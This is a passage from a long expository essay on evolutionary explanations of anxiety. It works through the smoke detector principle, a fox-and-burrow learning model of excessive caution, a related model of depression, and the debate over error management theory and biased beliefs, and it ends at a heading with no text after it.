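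In 1992, the biologist Lee Dugatkin tested how boldness affects survival in guppies. He classed the fish as bold, ordinary or timid by how readily they approached a predator, the smallmouth bass, and then kept them in a tank with one. After 60 hours, 40% of the timid guppies and 15% of the ordinary ones were still alive, but none of the bold ones. Approaching a predator can therefore be deadly. But because the bass was always there, the experiment could not measure what timid fish lose through false alarms, such as food and mates, and so can't show how timid a guppy should be.

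The best-known human evidence comes from Lee, Wadsworth and Hotopf (2006), in *The protective role of trait anxiety*. They followed 4,070 people born in Britain in 1946, whose teachers had rated their anxiety at ages 13 and 15. Those with low anxiety at 13 died in accidents before age 25 at 5.9 times the rate of their more anxious peers. For those with low anxiety at 15, the rate was 1.8 times as high. Marginal Revolution's *The benefits, and costs, of anxiety* (2006) reports that, based on the ratings at 13, 0.72% of the non-anxious group died in accidents, compared with 0.1% of the anxious group.

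In a cohort of this size, those percentages imply fewer than 30 accidental deaths, so the 5.9 is very imprecise. Less anxious teenagers may also differ from others in ways that matter more than fear, such as impulsiveness. After 25, however, people who had been less anxious as teenagers had lower death rates from causes other than accidents. Early deaths have a greater effect on natural selection because they prevent more future births, so the overall pattern could still favour anxiety, but the study did not count offspring.

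Mykletun, Bjerkeset, Øverland and colleagues (2009) analysed far more deaths in *Levels of anxiety and depression as predictors of mortality*. They used data from HUNT, a health survey of a Norwegian county, to follow 61,349 adults for an average of 4.4 years, during which 2,309 died. Participants had completed a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 21, about their anxiety over the previous two weeks. The last two columns give each group's odds of dying relative to people who scored 5 or 6.

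| Anxiety score | People | Deaths | Adjusted for age and sex | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 22,112 | 1,040 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 3–4 | 14,752 | 460 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 5–6 | 10,983 | 328 | 1 | 1 |
| 7–21 | 13,502 | 481 | 1.25 | 1.07 |

Mortality was higher at both ends of the anxiety scale than in the middle, which is what we would expect if people can have too little anxiety as well as too much. But the least anxious group had the highest mortality only after full adjustment for physical illness, disability, smoking and other factors. This adjustment is right if illness makes people anxious and also kills them, but it hides some of the harm anxiety does if years of anxiety damage people's health. The researchers measured anxiety and health at the same time, so they could not separate these possibilities.

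The study also found that, after full adjustment, people with depression but not anxiety had 37% higher odds of dying than people with neither condition, while people with both had about the same odds as those with neither. Anxiety may have led some people with both to see a doctor sooner, though the study did not test this.

Salali, Uysal and Bevan (2021), in *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, studied precautions rather than deaths. In April and May 2020 they surveyed 1,088 people in the UK and 3,935 in Turkey, recruited mainly online. People who were more anxious about COVID-19 reported taking more precautions, such as staying at home and avoiding crowds. The correlations were 0.22 in the UK and 0.21 in Turkey, so differences in anxiety accounted for only about 5% of the variation in precautions.

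Salali and colleagues conclude that anxiety can help reduce the risk of infection, but they did not measure infections. They asked people how anxious they felt at that moment and how they had behaved at the start of the epidemic, so they measured anxiety after the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Some of the correlation between anxiety and behaviour may come from overlapping questions, because one anxiety item asked about stress over leaving the house.

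None of the three human studies measured a threshold. An anxiety score reflects how often a person's alarm goes off, which depends on the dangers they meet as well as on their threshold. A fearless person could score 2, and so could an ordinary person with a quiet life. A better test would show people cues that range from harmless to threatening, record when they respond, and then follow them for years.

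Anxiety severe enough to bring people to a psychiatrist may not protect them, though moderate anxiety still could. *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders*, a study of people born in Denmark between 1955 and 2006, found excess deaths among patients who had received psychiatric care for an anxiety disorder.

### Why only some people are disabled by anxiety

The smoke detector principle explains why everyone has false alarms, but not why a minority are disabled by them. This is the main objection to applying it to anxiety disorders. By one estimate that Bateson and colleagues cite, 28.8% of Americans have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, but the ancestors of the other 71% presumably faced the same evolutionary pressures.

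The threshold for anxiety may vary between people, as height does. Marks and Nesse suggest that many people with severe anxiety have no specific defect and are at the far end of a normal range. They cite a study of 2,163 pairs of female twins, which found that some genetic and environmental risk factors affect all phobias and others affect only one kind.

The bell-curve model suggests why selection might leave so many people at the anxious end. In one of Nesse's cases, H is 1,000 times D, lions make 10% of the noises and d′ is 2. A threshold one standard deviation too low raises the impala's average loss by about 3%, while one that is too high by the same amount raises it by about 67%. Selection would therefore remove overly calm impalas much faster than overly nervous ones.

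But this answer is incomplete. In the same example, even an impala that ran from every noise would lose only 4% more than one with the best threshold, so no amount of fear could disable it. Frequent alarms are worthwhile in the model because each one is assumed to do little harm. Someone who can no longer work or leave the house loses far more than a few calories. If alarms do that much harm, D is large, and the best threshold is higher. The principle can explain why a threshold is low enough to cause many unnecessary alarms, but it doesn't explain by itself why those alarms disable some people.

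Bateson and colleagues also suggest that some anxious patients are right to be anxious. These patients may have a low threshold because they live among real dangers or would cope badly with them. Better housing or more money might help them more than being persuaded that the world is safe. Bateson and colleagues compare reducing anxiety without reducing the danger to taking the battery out of a smoke detector. However, they accept that in other patients the mechanism has gone wrong, and they do not estimate how many patients are in each group. *On the Adaptive Nature of Anxiety*, a preprint that also uses signal detection theory, notes that researchers still have no agreed way to tell adaptive from maladaptive anxiety.

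In the interview *Why Did Evolution Leave Us Vulnerable to Mental Disorders*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab argues to Nesse that once anxiety keeps itself going, as when fear of panic brings on more panic, it is a genuine disorder and no longer just a useful defence that occurs too often. Nesse largely agrees. He regards most mental disorders as failures of control systems, and says that systems that respond strongly to small changes are less stable. Selection balances the benefits of a strong response against the risk of instability, so some failures are inevitable. On this account, panic disorder is a malfunction to which a sensitive alarm system is prone, even though false alarms themselves are normal.

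### Old alarms in new surroundings

Nesse also argues that modern life presents cues that our defences did not evolve to handle. Many people with a phobia of snakes live in cities and almost never see one. In a more natural environment, they would learn from experience and from other people which snakes are dangerous. They have little chance to learn this in a city, so even an image of a snake can terrify them for years.

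His other example is heart failure, in which the kidneys retain fluid as if the body were dehydrated. Similarly, a panic attack prepares the body to escape from a predator, although few people now meet one.

The mismatch also leaves people with too little fear of some modern dangers. Marks and Nesse observe that people readily fear snakes, spiders, heights and darkness, but seldom fear cars, guns or cigarettes, which kill far more people. They argue that these dangers are too new for selection to have shaped our fears of them. This pattern is hard to explain if modern life simply makes people more anxious, but we would expect it if the alarm still responds mainly to ancient cues.

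When an old danger disappears, alarms become less useful but not more frequent. Suppose the share of noises an impala hears that are caused by lions falls from 10% to 0.1%, while its threshold for running stays the same. The false share of its alarms rises from 89% to 99.9%, but it runs from slightly fewer noises, 912 in every 1,000 instead of 921. To explain why modern people might have more alarms than their ancestors did, Nesse has to appeal to new triggers, or to a lack of the experience that would have raised the threshold.

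The novelty of the modern environment also doesn't explain why only some people become ill, since most people who live in cities do not have a snake phobia. In the heart failure example, some people retain harmful amounts of fluid because their hearts are failing, which explains why others do not. For panic and phobias, the modern environment can be only part of the explanation, alongside differences in genes, experience and circumstances.

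### Does the explanation help patients?

The evolutionary account could still be useful in treatment. Science Connected Magazine's *Doctors Prefer to Explain Anxiety As an Evolutionary Response* (2026) reports that it appeals to doctors. Nesse, who specialised in treating panic disorder, believes that explaining why anxiety is useful often helps patients in behaviour therapy. Someone who learns that a racing heart is part of a normal escape response may find it less frightening.

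But a doctor's preference for an explanation doesn't show that it helps patients. A trial could randomly assign patients who are starting the same therapy to hear either the evolutionary account or an equally long explanation based on genes and brain chemistry. It could then compare the two groups' symptoms some months later, and how many patients in each had completed the treatment. The trial should also check for harm, because a patient who hears that anxiety is protective might be less willing to stop avoiding what they fear.

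## How experience moves the threshold, and how a learner gets stuck

So far the impala's threshold has been fixed, as if selection had set it once for every impala. But places differ in how common lions are, how easily an animal can tell them from warthogs, and how much harm each error does. In two valleys where H is 1,000 times D and d′ is 2, lions might make 10% of the noises in one and 0.1% in the other. The best thresholds would then be −1.35 and 1. An impala that used the dangerous valley's threshold in the safe one would lose nearly three times as much as it would with the best threshold there. If it used the safe valley's threshold in the dangerous one, it would lose about 17 times as much as it would with the best threshold for that valley.

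No single inherited threshold suits both valleys, so an animal that might be born in either does better if it can adjust its threshold to what it meets.

### Habituation and sensitisation

If a cue keeps appearing and no harm follows, the animal can safely raise its threshold or respond more weakly. This is habituation, and it occurs even in very simple animals such as the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws less and less when touched repeatedly. Experience can also calm an animal when the threat remains. Nesse gives the example of experienced dogs, which stay calm at a signal that precedes an electric shock if they have learned that they can easily escape it.

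Sensitisation is the opposite adjustment. Each attack is evidence that predators are common, and each narrow escape suggests the animal has less margin for error than it thought, so its threshold should fall. This holds only if fleeing sooner would have been safer. An animal that learns that fleeing hardly ever works should raise its threshold instead.

In many species, stress early in life or before birth can also lower the threshold for later stress responses and lead to stress-related disease.

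### When a false alarm counts as evidence

Sensitisation works well as long as alarms and dangers tend to occur together. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may develop when the system responds to a false alarm as it would to a real danger. People who have had a panic attack become more cautious and more likely to have another, just as they would if a predator had chased them. A second attack lowers the threshold further. Many people go on to develop agoraphobia, a fear of places from which escape would be hard, and stay at home for weeks. When they do go out, even a slight cue can set off another attack.

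Such a loop could escalate quickly. Suppose a woman's alarm system starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a supermarket is dangerous, and each panic attack doubles those odds. After ten attacks the odds are about even, although nothing dangerous has ever happened to her there.

Nesse suggests that a drug that prevents attacks might do more than relieve symptoms, because it would stop the false evidence and let the threshold rise again. Bergstrom and Meacham (2016), in *Depression and anxiety*, describe a faster loop within a single attack. The patient takes her racing heart as a sign of a medical emergency, which frightens her and makes her heart race more.

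Both loops involve an alarm system that misreads its own output. A learner can also become too fearful without making any such mistake.

### The fox and the burrow

In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) try to explain why only some people suffer from excessive anxiety. In their model, a fox comes across burrows one at a time. Each burrow contains either a rabbit, which the fox can eat, or a badger, which may injure it. The fox can dig or walk away, and it finds out what a burrow contains only if it digs.

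The fox lives in either a good place, where a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, or a bad place, where three quarters do. Both are equally common, and the fox doesn't know which one it is in. A rabbit is worth 1 and a badger −1, so digging is worth 0.5 on average in a good place and −0.5 in a bad one. Walking away is worth 0, because the fox can find other food. The fox has a 5% chance of dying between one burrow and the next, whatever it does.

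A badger is three times as likely in a bad place as in a good one, so by Bayes' theorem each badger triples the odds that the place is bad. Each rabbit divides those odds by three. The table shows what happens to an unlucky fox.

| Burrow | The fox finds | Odds that the place is bad | Probability | Dig at the next burrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% | Yes |
| First | Badger | 3 to 1 | 75% | Yes |
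| Second | Rabbit | 1 to 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Third | Badger | 3 to 1 | 75% | Yes |
| Fourth | Badger | 9 to 1 | 90% | No |

At 75%, the next dig loses 0.25 on average, but it is still worthwhile for what the fox may learn. If the place turns out to be good, a lifetime of digging there is worth about 10 rabbits. At 90%, that prospect is too unlikely to justify the risk. The fox stops digging, so it gets no further evidence and believes for the rest of its life that the place is probably bad.

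Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what a population of such foxes would believe after 20 burrows. In good places, 11.1% wrongly thought the place was probably bad, while in bad places only 0.2% wrongly thought it was probably good. An overconfident fox keeps digging, so it soon meets badgers and corrects its belief.

A fox gives up once it has met two more badgers than rabbits. In a good place, the chance that badgers ever get one ahead is 1/3, so the chance that they ever get two ahead is 1/3 × 1/3, which gives the 11.1%. More than half of the foxes that give up in good places do so because they met badgers at their first two burrows.

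This source of excess caution differs from the smoke detector principle. A badger harms the fox no more than a rabbit benefits it, so neither error is much worse than the other. The fox is too cautious only because its caution stops it from learning.

### Why a more hopeful fox does worse

Meacham and Bergstrom found that any rule that made foxes give up less easily would lower their average payoff. Applying their values to three possible rules shows why. The payoffs are averages over a fox's life, in rabbits.

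| Gives up when badgers are ahead by | Share that give up in a good place | Payoff in a good place | Payoff in a bad place | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
| 2 (best) | 11.1% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |

If foxes waited for a third badger before giving up, two thirds fewer would give up wrongly, and the average payoff in a good place would rise by 0.64. But every fox in a bad place would have to meet a third badger before it stopped, which would lower the average payoff there by 0.75. Selection favours the rule with the highest average payoff, so it keeps the one that leaves one fox in nine stuck.

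The foxes that stop are not reasoning badly either. Eventually all the long-lived foxes in bad places stop, and so do a ninth of those in good places. So nine out of ten foxes that have stopped were right to stop, which matches their 90% confidence.

The 11.1% depends on invented values, so we should not compare it with the share of people who have an anxiety disorder. If foxes had a 20% chance of dying between burrows instead of 5%, for example, knowledge would be worth less to them. The best rule would then be to give up as soon as badgers were one ahead, and a third of the foxes in good places would get stuck. Meacham and Bergstrom report that the general pattern, with far more pessimists than optimists, holds when the parameters change.

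### Adding a cue

In the simple model, the fox can use only its past experience. In a second version, it can also listen at the burrow first, so it has to set a threshold. Badgers are usually louder than rabbits. The average loudness is 0 for a rabbit in either place, 2 for a badger in a good place and 1 for a badger in a bad place, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every case. This makes d′, the measure used for the impala, 4 in a good place and 2 in a bad one. Badgers occupy 20% of burrows in both places. The harm from meeting one now equals the benefit of catching 19 rabbits, so the fox should stay away if the chance of a badger is above 1 in 20.

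A fox that knew it was in a good place would dig at any burrow quieter than 0.81, but if it knew the place was bad, it would dig only at burrows quieter than 0.11. A fox that isn't sure should set its threshold between the two, depending on how likely it thinks each kind of place is. A fox that used the 0.11 threshold in a good place would catch only 59% of the rabbits, instead of the 95% it would catch with the right one.

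After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good places wrongly believed the place was probably bad, and 4.5% of those in bad places wrongly believed it was probably good. The asymmetry is much smaller than before, partly because a fox can now learn a little from burrows it leaves alone. Very loud noises are far more likely in a good place, so a pessimistic fox that hears enough of them will eventually realise its mistake.

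Foxes can become too cautious in two ways. One fox digs at a fairly quiet burrow and meets a badger. Another has never met a badger, but by chance has heard fewer loud noises than it would expect in a good place, so it concludes that danger gives little warning. Meacham and Bergstrom speculate that the first case resembles post-traumatic stress disorder and the second resembles anxiety in people who believe the world is unpredictable.

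### Exposure therapy

If a fox stays in error because it avoids digging, forcing it to dig should correct the error. Meacham and Bergstrom point out that therapists do much the same in exposure therapy, the main treatment for phobias, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear until the fear subsides. According to Nesse, brief exposures don't work, but exposures lasting from many minutes to hours reliably cure simple phobias.

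In the simple model, a stuck fox in a good place has a 75% chance of finding a rabbit if someone makes it dig once. Finding a rabbit lowers the fox's belief that the place is bad from 90% to 75%, and it starts digging again unprompted. But it still has a 1 in 3 chance of getting stuck again later. If someone keeps making the fox dig until it has found three more rabbits than badgers, that risk falls to 1 in 27. A single forced dig can also backfire, because finding a badger would raise the fox's belief that the place is bad to 96%.

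The success of exposure therapy is only weak evidence for the fox model, since any theory in which avoidance preserves fear would predict it. The model also implies that a therapist has to know that the feared thing is safe. In a bad place, each forced dig loses 0.5 on average, and an observer who sees only that a fox has stopped digging can't tell which kind of place it is in.

Like the fox that listens, a patient may be able to get useful evidence before facing the feared situation. In *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) describe a patient called Susie who avoided coffee shops because she thought that everyone there was well dressed and would mock her. Her therapist encouraged her to test this belief, so she stood outside one for an hour and noted what people wore. Most were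 dressed casually, and this alone gave her the courage to start going in.

### Why fears grow

Meacham and Bergstrom acknowledge that their model does not cover the details of particular disorders, or environments that change during an animal's life. It also leaves out self-fulfilling fears. A student who is anxious about exams may do badly because of the anxiety and so become more anxious, whereas a fox's fear of badgers doesn't make it meet more of them.

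Moutoussis and colleagues raise a more general objection to explaining anxiety by avoidance. Avoidance can slow the correction of a false belief, but it can't make the belief stronger. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a café is dangerous, and that a dangerous café would harm him on half of his visits. After one uneventful visit, he should lower that chance to 33%. If he stays away, it should remain at 50%. Nobody avoids a feared situation perfectly, so his fear should slowly fade.

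This does happen in rodents. In one experiment, they learned that a shock came about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then let them escape by jumping over a barrier, and at the same moment switched the shocks off. The animals quickly learned to jump and kept jumping for many trials, but occasionally they jumped late and no shock came. After 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to arrive.

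But in people who develop an anxiety disorder, fear often grows although the feared disaster never happens. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that these people treat safe experiences as near misses. After an uneventful visit to a coffee shop, Susie might conclude that she had only just escaped ridicule. Lowering the threshold makes sense after a narrow escape from a real predator, but someone who does so after an imagined escape is treating evidence of safety as evidence of danger. This could explain the growing fear, which the fox model can't, but it is still a hypothesis, and Moutoussis and colleagues propose brain-imaging experiments to test it.

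### A similar model of depression

*Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues, 2015), published a year before the fox model, presents a related model of depression. At each step, an individual either tries or rests. Trying gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and resting is worth 0. Trying succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones.

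Unlike the fox's surroundings, these conditions change. Sometimes they have a 40% chance of switching at each step, and sometimes only 1%. The individual has to work out from its successes and failures how good conditions are and how quickly they change. Nobody gets stuck for ever, because the longer an individual rests, the more likely it is that conditions have improved. But after 1,000 steps, 9% of individuals in good, slowly changing conditions were resting when they should have been trying. Most individuals that rested in good conditions had been in bad ones until fairly recently.

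A lucky start has opposite effects in the two models. A fox that has found 20 rabbits in a row is very unlikely to become pessimistic, because it would give up only after meeting 22 more badgers than rabbits. In the depression model, an individual that has had 20 successes in a row has learned that conditions seldom change. When it then fails a few times, it concludes that bad times have come and will last, so it rests for a long time. An individual with only five early successes thinks that conditions change often, and needs more failures before it rests for as long. Trimmer and colleagues note that this result depends on good conditions being as likely to turn bad as bad ones are to turn good.

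They also found, unexpectedly, that expecting pressure from others can make an individual try less often. After many failures, an individual left to itself waits 13 steps between attempts. One that expects others to make it try half the time waits 44 steps if the pressure never comes, because it expects to get the information anyway and so has less reason to try by itself.

The model treats depression purely as inactivity, and leaves out the misery and the more severe, melancholic forms of the illness. Read, Bentley and Haig (2016) explained in *George C Williams Prize 2015* why the paper had won an award for research in evolutionary medicine, but wrote that they had no idea how many cases of depression the model might explain.

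### Do people fall into the trap?

Researchers who study decisions call this problem the hot stove effect. Someone who wrongly believes that an option is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief (Rich and Gureckis, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, 2015). *The limits of learning* (2018), by the same researchers, showed that people can keep a false belief in this way despite extensive experience. In the experiment, as summarised in slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), participants repeatedly decided whether to open a package, which was harmful only if it had two features together, such as being both blue and square. Participants who learned only what was in the packages they opened attended to one feature, while those who saw the result either way attended to both.

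Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a similar task with wooden blocks. Placing a block on a machine won a reward unless the block had, for example, white stripes. Adults who had lost by trying such a block tended to avoid similar blocks, and so settled on a simpler, false rule, such as that all striped blocks were bad. Children aged four to seven also expected the similar blocks to be bad, but they tried them anyway and were better at finding the true rule. Adults given the kind of evidence that children had gathered learned as well as children did. This is good evidence that the adults went wrong because they lacked information, though losing a reward in a game is very different from having a phobia.

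Studies of anxious people don't clearly support the fox model. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* found six studies of anxiety and exploration. More anxious people explored more in three of them and less in the other three. But the model doesn't predict that anxious people will explore less in a new task. A stuck fox uses the same rule as every other fox and has only had worse luck with burrows, so it should approach an unfamiliar problem like any other fox. A better test would be to randomly give people good or bad luck early in a task, then see who stops exploring and whether making them continue corrects their beliefs.

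People may also differ in how fast they learn from bad outcomes. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes some studies in which anxious people learned unusually fast from bad outcomes, and others that found no relationship between anxiety and learning speed. If the first studies are right, luck is only part of the explanation, because a fast learner needs less bad luck to get stuck. *Predator or provider?*, which models how wild animals learn about humans, shows how luck and fast learning could combine. Whenever some humans in the model were dangerous, animals that gave more weight to their latest encounter were more likely to end up avoiding humans. Once they avoided humans completely, they could no longer learn that most were safe.

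## Whether frequent false alarms require false beliefs, and how the principle can be tested

A fox that stops digging in a good place does so because it has come to believe something false. But an impala that runs from a warthog may correctly believe that the noise is almost certainly harmless, and still be right to run. Some psychologists who have extended the smoke detector principle to human judgement blur this difference and argue that selection has given people biased beliefs as well as low thresholds.

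### Error management theory

Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, give three conditions under which selection should favour biased judgement. People must be uncertain about something, their judgements about it must have affected survival or reproduction over many generations, and one kind of error must have done more harm than the other. Selection then favours whatever makes the more harmful error less frequent, even if the total number of errors rises. On this view, many biases that psychologists regard as flaws in human reasoning may be adaptations.

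Their main example is courtship. They argue that an ancestral man lost more by overlooking a woman's interest than by imagining it, so men should overestimate it. They also argue that a woman's worse mistake was to trust a man who would not stay to help raise a child, so women should underestimate men's commitment. Haselton and Buss asked 168 women how strongly various actions, such as holding a man's hand, would indicate that they wanted sex with him. A group of 121 men rated what the same actions would indicate if a woman did them. The men gave significantly higher ratings for every action except saying that she would like to spend her life with him. When the questions were about men's wish for a long-term relationship, the women gave significantly lower ratings than the men for all but three actions.

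The women may have understated their own interest. But they also gave lower ratings than the men when they judged other women, which makes this explanation less likely.

In another example, a 1998 study, Duntley and Buss asked people how likely they would be to kill someone in certain circumstances, such as for a million dollars, and how likely someone else would be to kill them in the same circumstances. The answers were 10% for themselves and 80% for the other person. Haselton and Buss suggest that people overestimate other people's aggression because underestimating it could be fatal, though they accept that people may also judge themselves too favourably. The gap suggests that at least one of the figures is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

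Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), derive the theory from signal detection. In their example, someone sees a long thin shape in the grass, in a place where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. Stepping away from a stick wastes 1 unit, and failing to step away from a snake loses between 1 and 50. Stepping away is worthwhile once the likelihood ratio of snake to stick reaches 9 divided by the loss from a miss. With a loss of 1, the shape must look nine times more typical of a snake than of a stick. With a loss of 10, the criterion is 0.9, although Haselton and Nettle print 0.82, which is 9/11 and may come from the same slip that gave Nesse 1/11 instead of 1/9.

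With a loss of 50, the criterion is 0.18. Haselton and Nettle write that the person should then see a snake even though a stick is over five times more likely, given the evidence. But that figure is only the likelihood ratio. Sticks are also nine times as common, so after accounting for both, a stick is 50 times more likely. Someone who knew this, and put the chance of a snake at 2%, would still be right to step away.

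### A low threshold needs no false belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that examples like this one involve no bias in belief. They distinguish biased behaviour, in which a person makes one kind of error more often than the other over many occasions, from biased beliefs, which depart systematically from the probabilities that Bayes' theorem would give on the same evidence. Haselton and Nettle conflate the two when they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true".

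McKay and Efferson imagine the actor George Clooney in a bar. He loses so much more from a missed opportunity than from a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested, and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. His belief about his chances is correct, although an observer might conclude that he greatly overestimates his charm.

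The same could be true of an experiment that Haselton and Nettle cite as evidence of a protective bias. People watched an experimenter fill two bottles from one box of sugar, yet they preferred the bottle labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". They need not have believed that the second bottle held poison. Choosing the first lost them nothing, so even the slightest doubt about the second was enough reason to avoid it.

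McKay and Efferson also give a formula for the belief that a person needs before acting. Let z be the cost asymmetry, which is the loss from the worse error divided by the loss from the milder one. Someone who always takes the better option should act when:

p > 1/(1 + z)

This is the impala's rule, p > D/H, in other symbols, because z is (H − D)/D and so 1 + z is H/D.

Real choices are less consistent, so McKay and Efferson assume that people are more likely to choose the better option when its advantage is larger. The belief needed to act with a probability of at least C is then 1/(1 + z) times 1 − ln((1 − C)/C)/k, where k measures how strongly choices respond to what is at stake. The last column of the table uses C = 90% and k = 3, the values in their illustration.

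| Cost asymmetry (z) | H/D | Belief needed, consistent choices | Belief needed, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 43% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 99 | 100 | 1% | 1.7% |

McKay and Efferson point out that the necessary belief falls most while the asymmetry is small. Raising z from 1 to 3 lowers it by 25 percentage points, whereas raising z from 9 to 99 lowers it by only 9. For rare threats, though, large asymmetries matter more. When a noise has a 2% chance of being a lion, an impala should run if its z is 99, but not if it is 1, 3 or 9.

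### Three routes to the same behaviour

A person who starts to act more cautiously, or more boldly, may have changed their mind about any of three things. McKay and Efferson use p for the chance that the situation is the one in which the worse error is possible, q for the chance that the losses are unequal, and z for how unequal they are if so.

On the red carpet at the Academy Awards, for example, a slap might embarrass Clooney so much that it is as bad as a missed opportunity. Elsewhere, a missed opportunity might be ten times worse. If he isn't sure which kind of occasion this is, and we ignore the noise in his choices, he should approach a woman when:

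p > 1/(2 + q(z − 1))

Suppose he thinks that z is 10, that q is 50%, and that a particular woman has a 12% chance of being interested. The formula gives a threshold of 15%, so he does not approach her. He would approach her if he raised his estimate of her interest to 16%, if he decided that a missed opportunity was 14 times worse than a slap, or if he decided that there was a 75% chance that this was an ordinary occasion. He would even approach her if he lowered his estimate of her interest to 8%, provided he thought a missed opportunity was 30 times worse than a slap. Someone who saw only that he approached her could not tell which of these four cases applied.

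We can't infer a biased belief from errors that mostly go one way, or infer from a change in behaviour which belief changed. McKay and Efferson apply this to Nesse's own example of coughing, where frequent unnecessary coughs do not require an inaccurate estimate of how likely an infection is.

### When biased belief could evolve

An inflated belief can produce the same behaviour as a low threshold. Suppose an animal responds only to threats it considers more likely than not. If it multiplies the true odds of a threat by z, it will respond on the same occasions as an animal that knows the true odds and responds when the probability is above 1/(1 + z). For the impala, with a z of 999, a one in a thousand chance of a lion would feel like an even chance.

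An inflated belief causes trouble when the animal uses it for any other decision. Suppose the impala must also decide whether to abandon a waterhole, which would lose it 50,000 kcal, to avoid an attack that would do 300,000 kcal of harm. If the chance of a lion is one in a thousand, leaving saves only 300 kcal on average, so the impala should stay. If it believed the chance was one in two, it would expect to save 150,000 kcal and would leave. Unlike an accurate belief, which suits every decision, an inflated one suits only the decision for which selection inflated it. An impala with both the inflated belief and the low threshold would do even worse, since it would run whenever the true chance was above one in a million.

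McKay and Efferson therefore argue that error management theory needs an extra assumption, which Haselton and Nettle do not state. Something must prevent the mind from forming or using accurate probabilities. Under that constraint, if a belief has to be wrong, it is better for it to be wrong in the safer direction.

McKay and Efferson use the example of the sound of an approaching object. The psychologist John Neuhoff played people sounds from loudspeakers that moved along cables. The listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer and faster than matching sounds that were fading. Neuhoff suggested that it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to know when the object will arrive and get ready in good time.

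Suppose a listener has to act when an approaching object arrives. She loses 1 unit for each second she is early and 10 for each second she is late, and her estimates of the arrival time are a second early half the time and a second late the other half. If she acts at the estimated time, she loses 5.5 units on average. If she leaves a margin by acting a second earlier, she loses only 1. She would also lose 1 if she heard every object as a second nearer than it is and acted on what she heard, so biased hearing helps only if she can't leave a margin.

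*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) defended the theory by listing reasons why people might need such help. We often lack good information about probabilities and losses, and combining what we have is slow and prone to error. A biased belief may take less energy to produce, allow a faster response, or be easier to evolve from existing mental mechanisms. And if every small step from a biased mind towards an accurate one makes an animal worse off, selection will keep the population biased, even though perfect accuracy would be better.

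Johnson and colleagues call the alternative to a biased belief a "cautious-action policy". Someone has such a policy if they look carefully before crossing every road because they know what a car could do to them. Their belief would be biased if they had an inborn tendency to think that a car was coming.

Their list shows that biased belief could evolve, but most of the same limits would also favour simply having a low threshold for responding. A cough reflex is fast, uses little energy and works without any belief. Johnson and colleagues themselves describe Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko's model of superstition, which makes no assumptions about beliefs and so applies even to bacteria. They also quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's conclusion that people do not reason as Bayes' theorem requires. This supports the idea that something limits human reasoning, but not that the resulting errors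 tend to be the safer ones.

The limits might exist because a general-purpose mind must compromise between many tasks. McKay and Efferson note that this is hard to reconcile with the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of specialised parts, since selection should then be free to make each part accurate at its own job. Another possible explanation is that the brain tissue needed for accurate probabilities would use too much energy.

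### Looking for the beliefs themselves

To find out whether people have biased beliefs, researchers need a task in which a biased person and an accurate one would behave differently. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett came close to such a task in 2009. Participants searched for fruit and other things on a computer, and guessed before each attempt whether it would be a hit or a miss. They earned the same for every correct guess and lost nothing for a wrong one, so neither kind of error was safer. The hits and misses came in a random order, like coin tosses, but participants expected streaks.

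McKay and Efferson point out that this is not necessarily evidence of a false belief. Every way of guessing does equally well on a random sequence, so someone who knew the sequence was random might also guess in streaks. As a test, they suggest tossing two coins in turn, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. A person who always bets that the last result will repeat will be right only 32% of the time. Anyone who kept betting on streaks would be losing money because of a mistaken belief.

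The courtship ratings are better evidence of a difference in belief than any count of slaps, because the participants gained nothing by giving higher or lower ratings. In similar studies, men and women watched the same conversation, and men saw more sexual interest in the woman. McKay and Efferson accept that men and women can hardly both be unbiased if they have the same evidence. But they may come to the experiment with different experience, so that each group's judgement is reasonable given its experience. If so, their judgements should converge as they see more of the same evidence.

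Even if a belief is biased, selection need not have produced it directly. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, argues that people inherit only a general ability to demand more or less evidence, and learn from experience when to use it. He points to studies in which women past the menopause and women keen to find a committed relationship did not underestimate men's commitment. The result for older women does little to separate the two accounts, because an inherited bias that responded to the risk of pregnancy would also disappear after the menopause.

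Fox accepts that people may inherit biases in what they perceive. Besides Neuhoff's sounds, he cites findings that spiders seem to approach faster than balls or ladybirds, and that a drop looks greater from the top than from the bottom. These are perhaps the most plausible cases for the theory, because someone dodging a fast-moving object has little time to weigh probabilities. But they do not show that selection has distorted people's considered beliefs.

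### Why a false-alarm rate proves little

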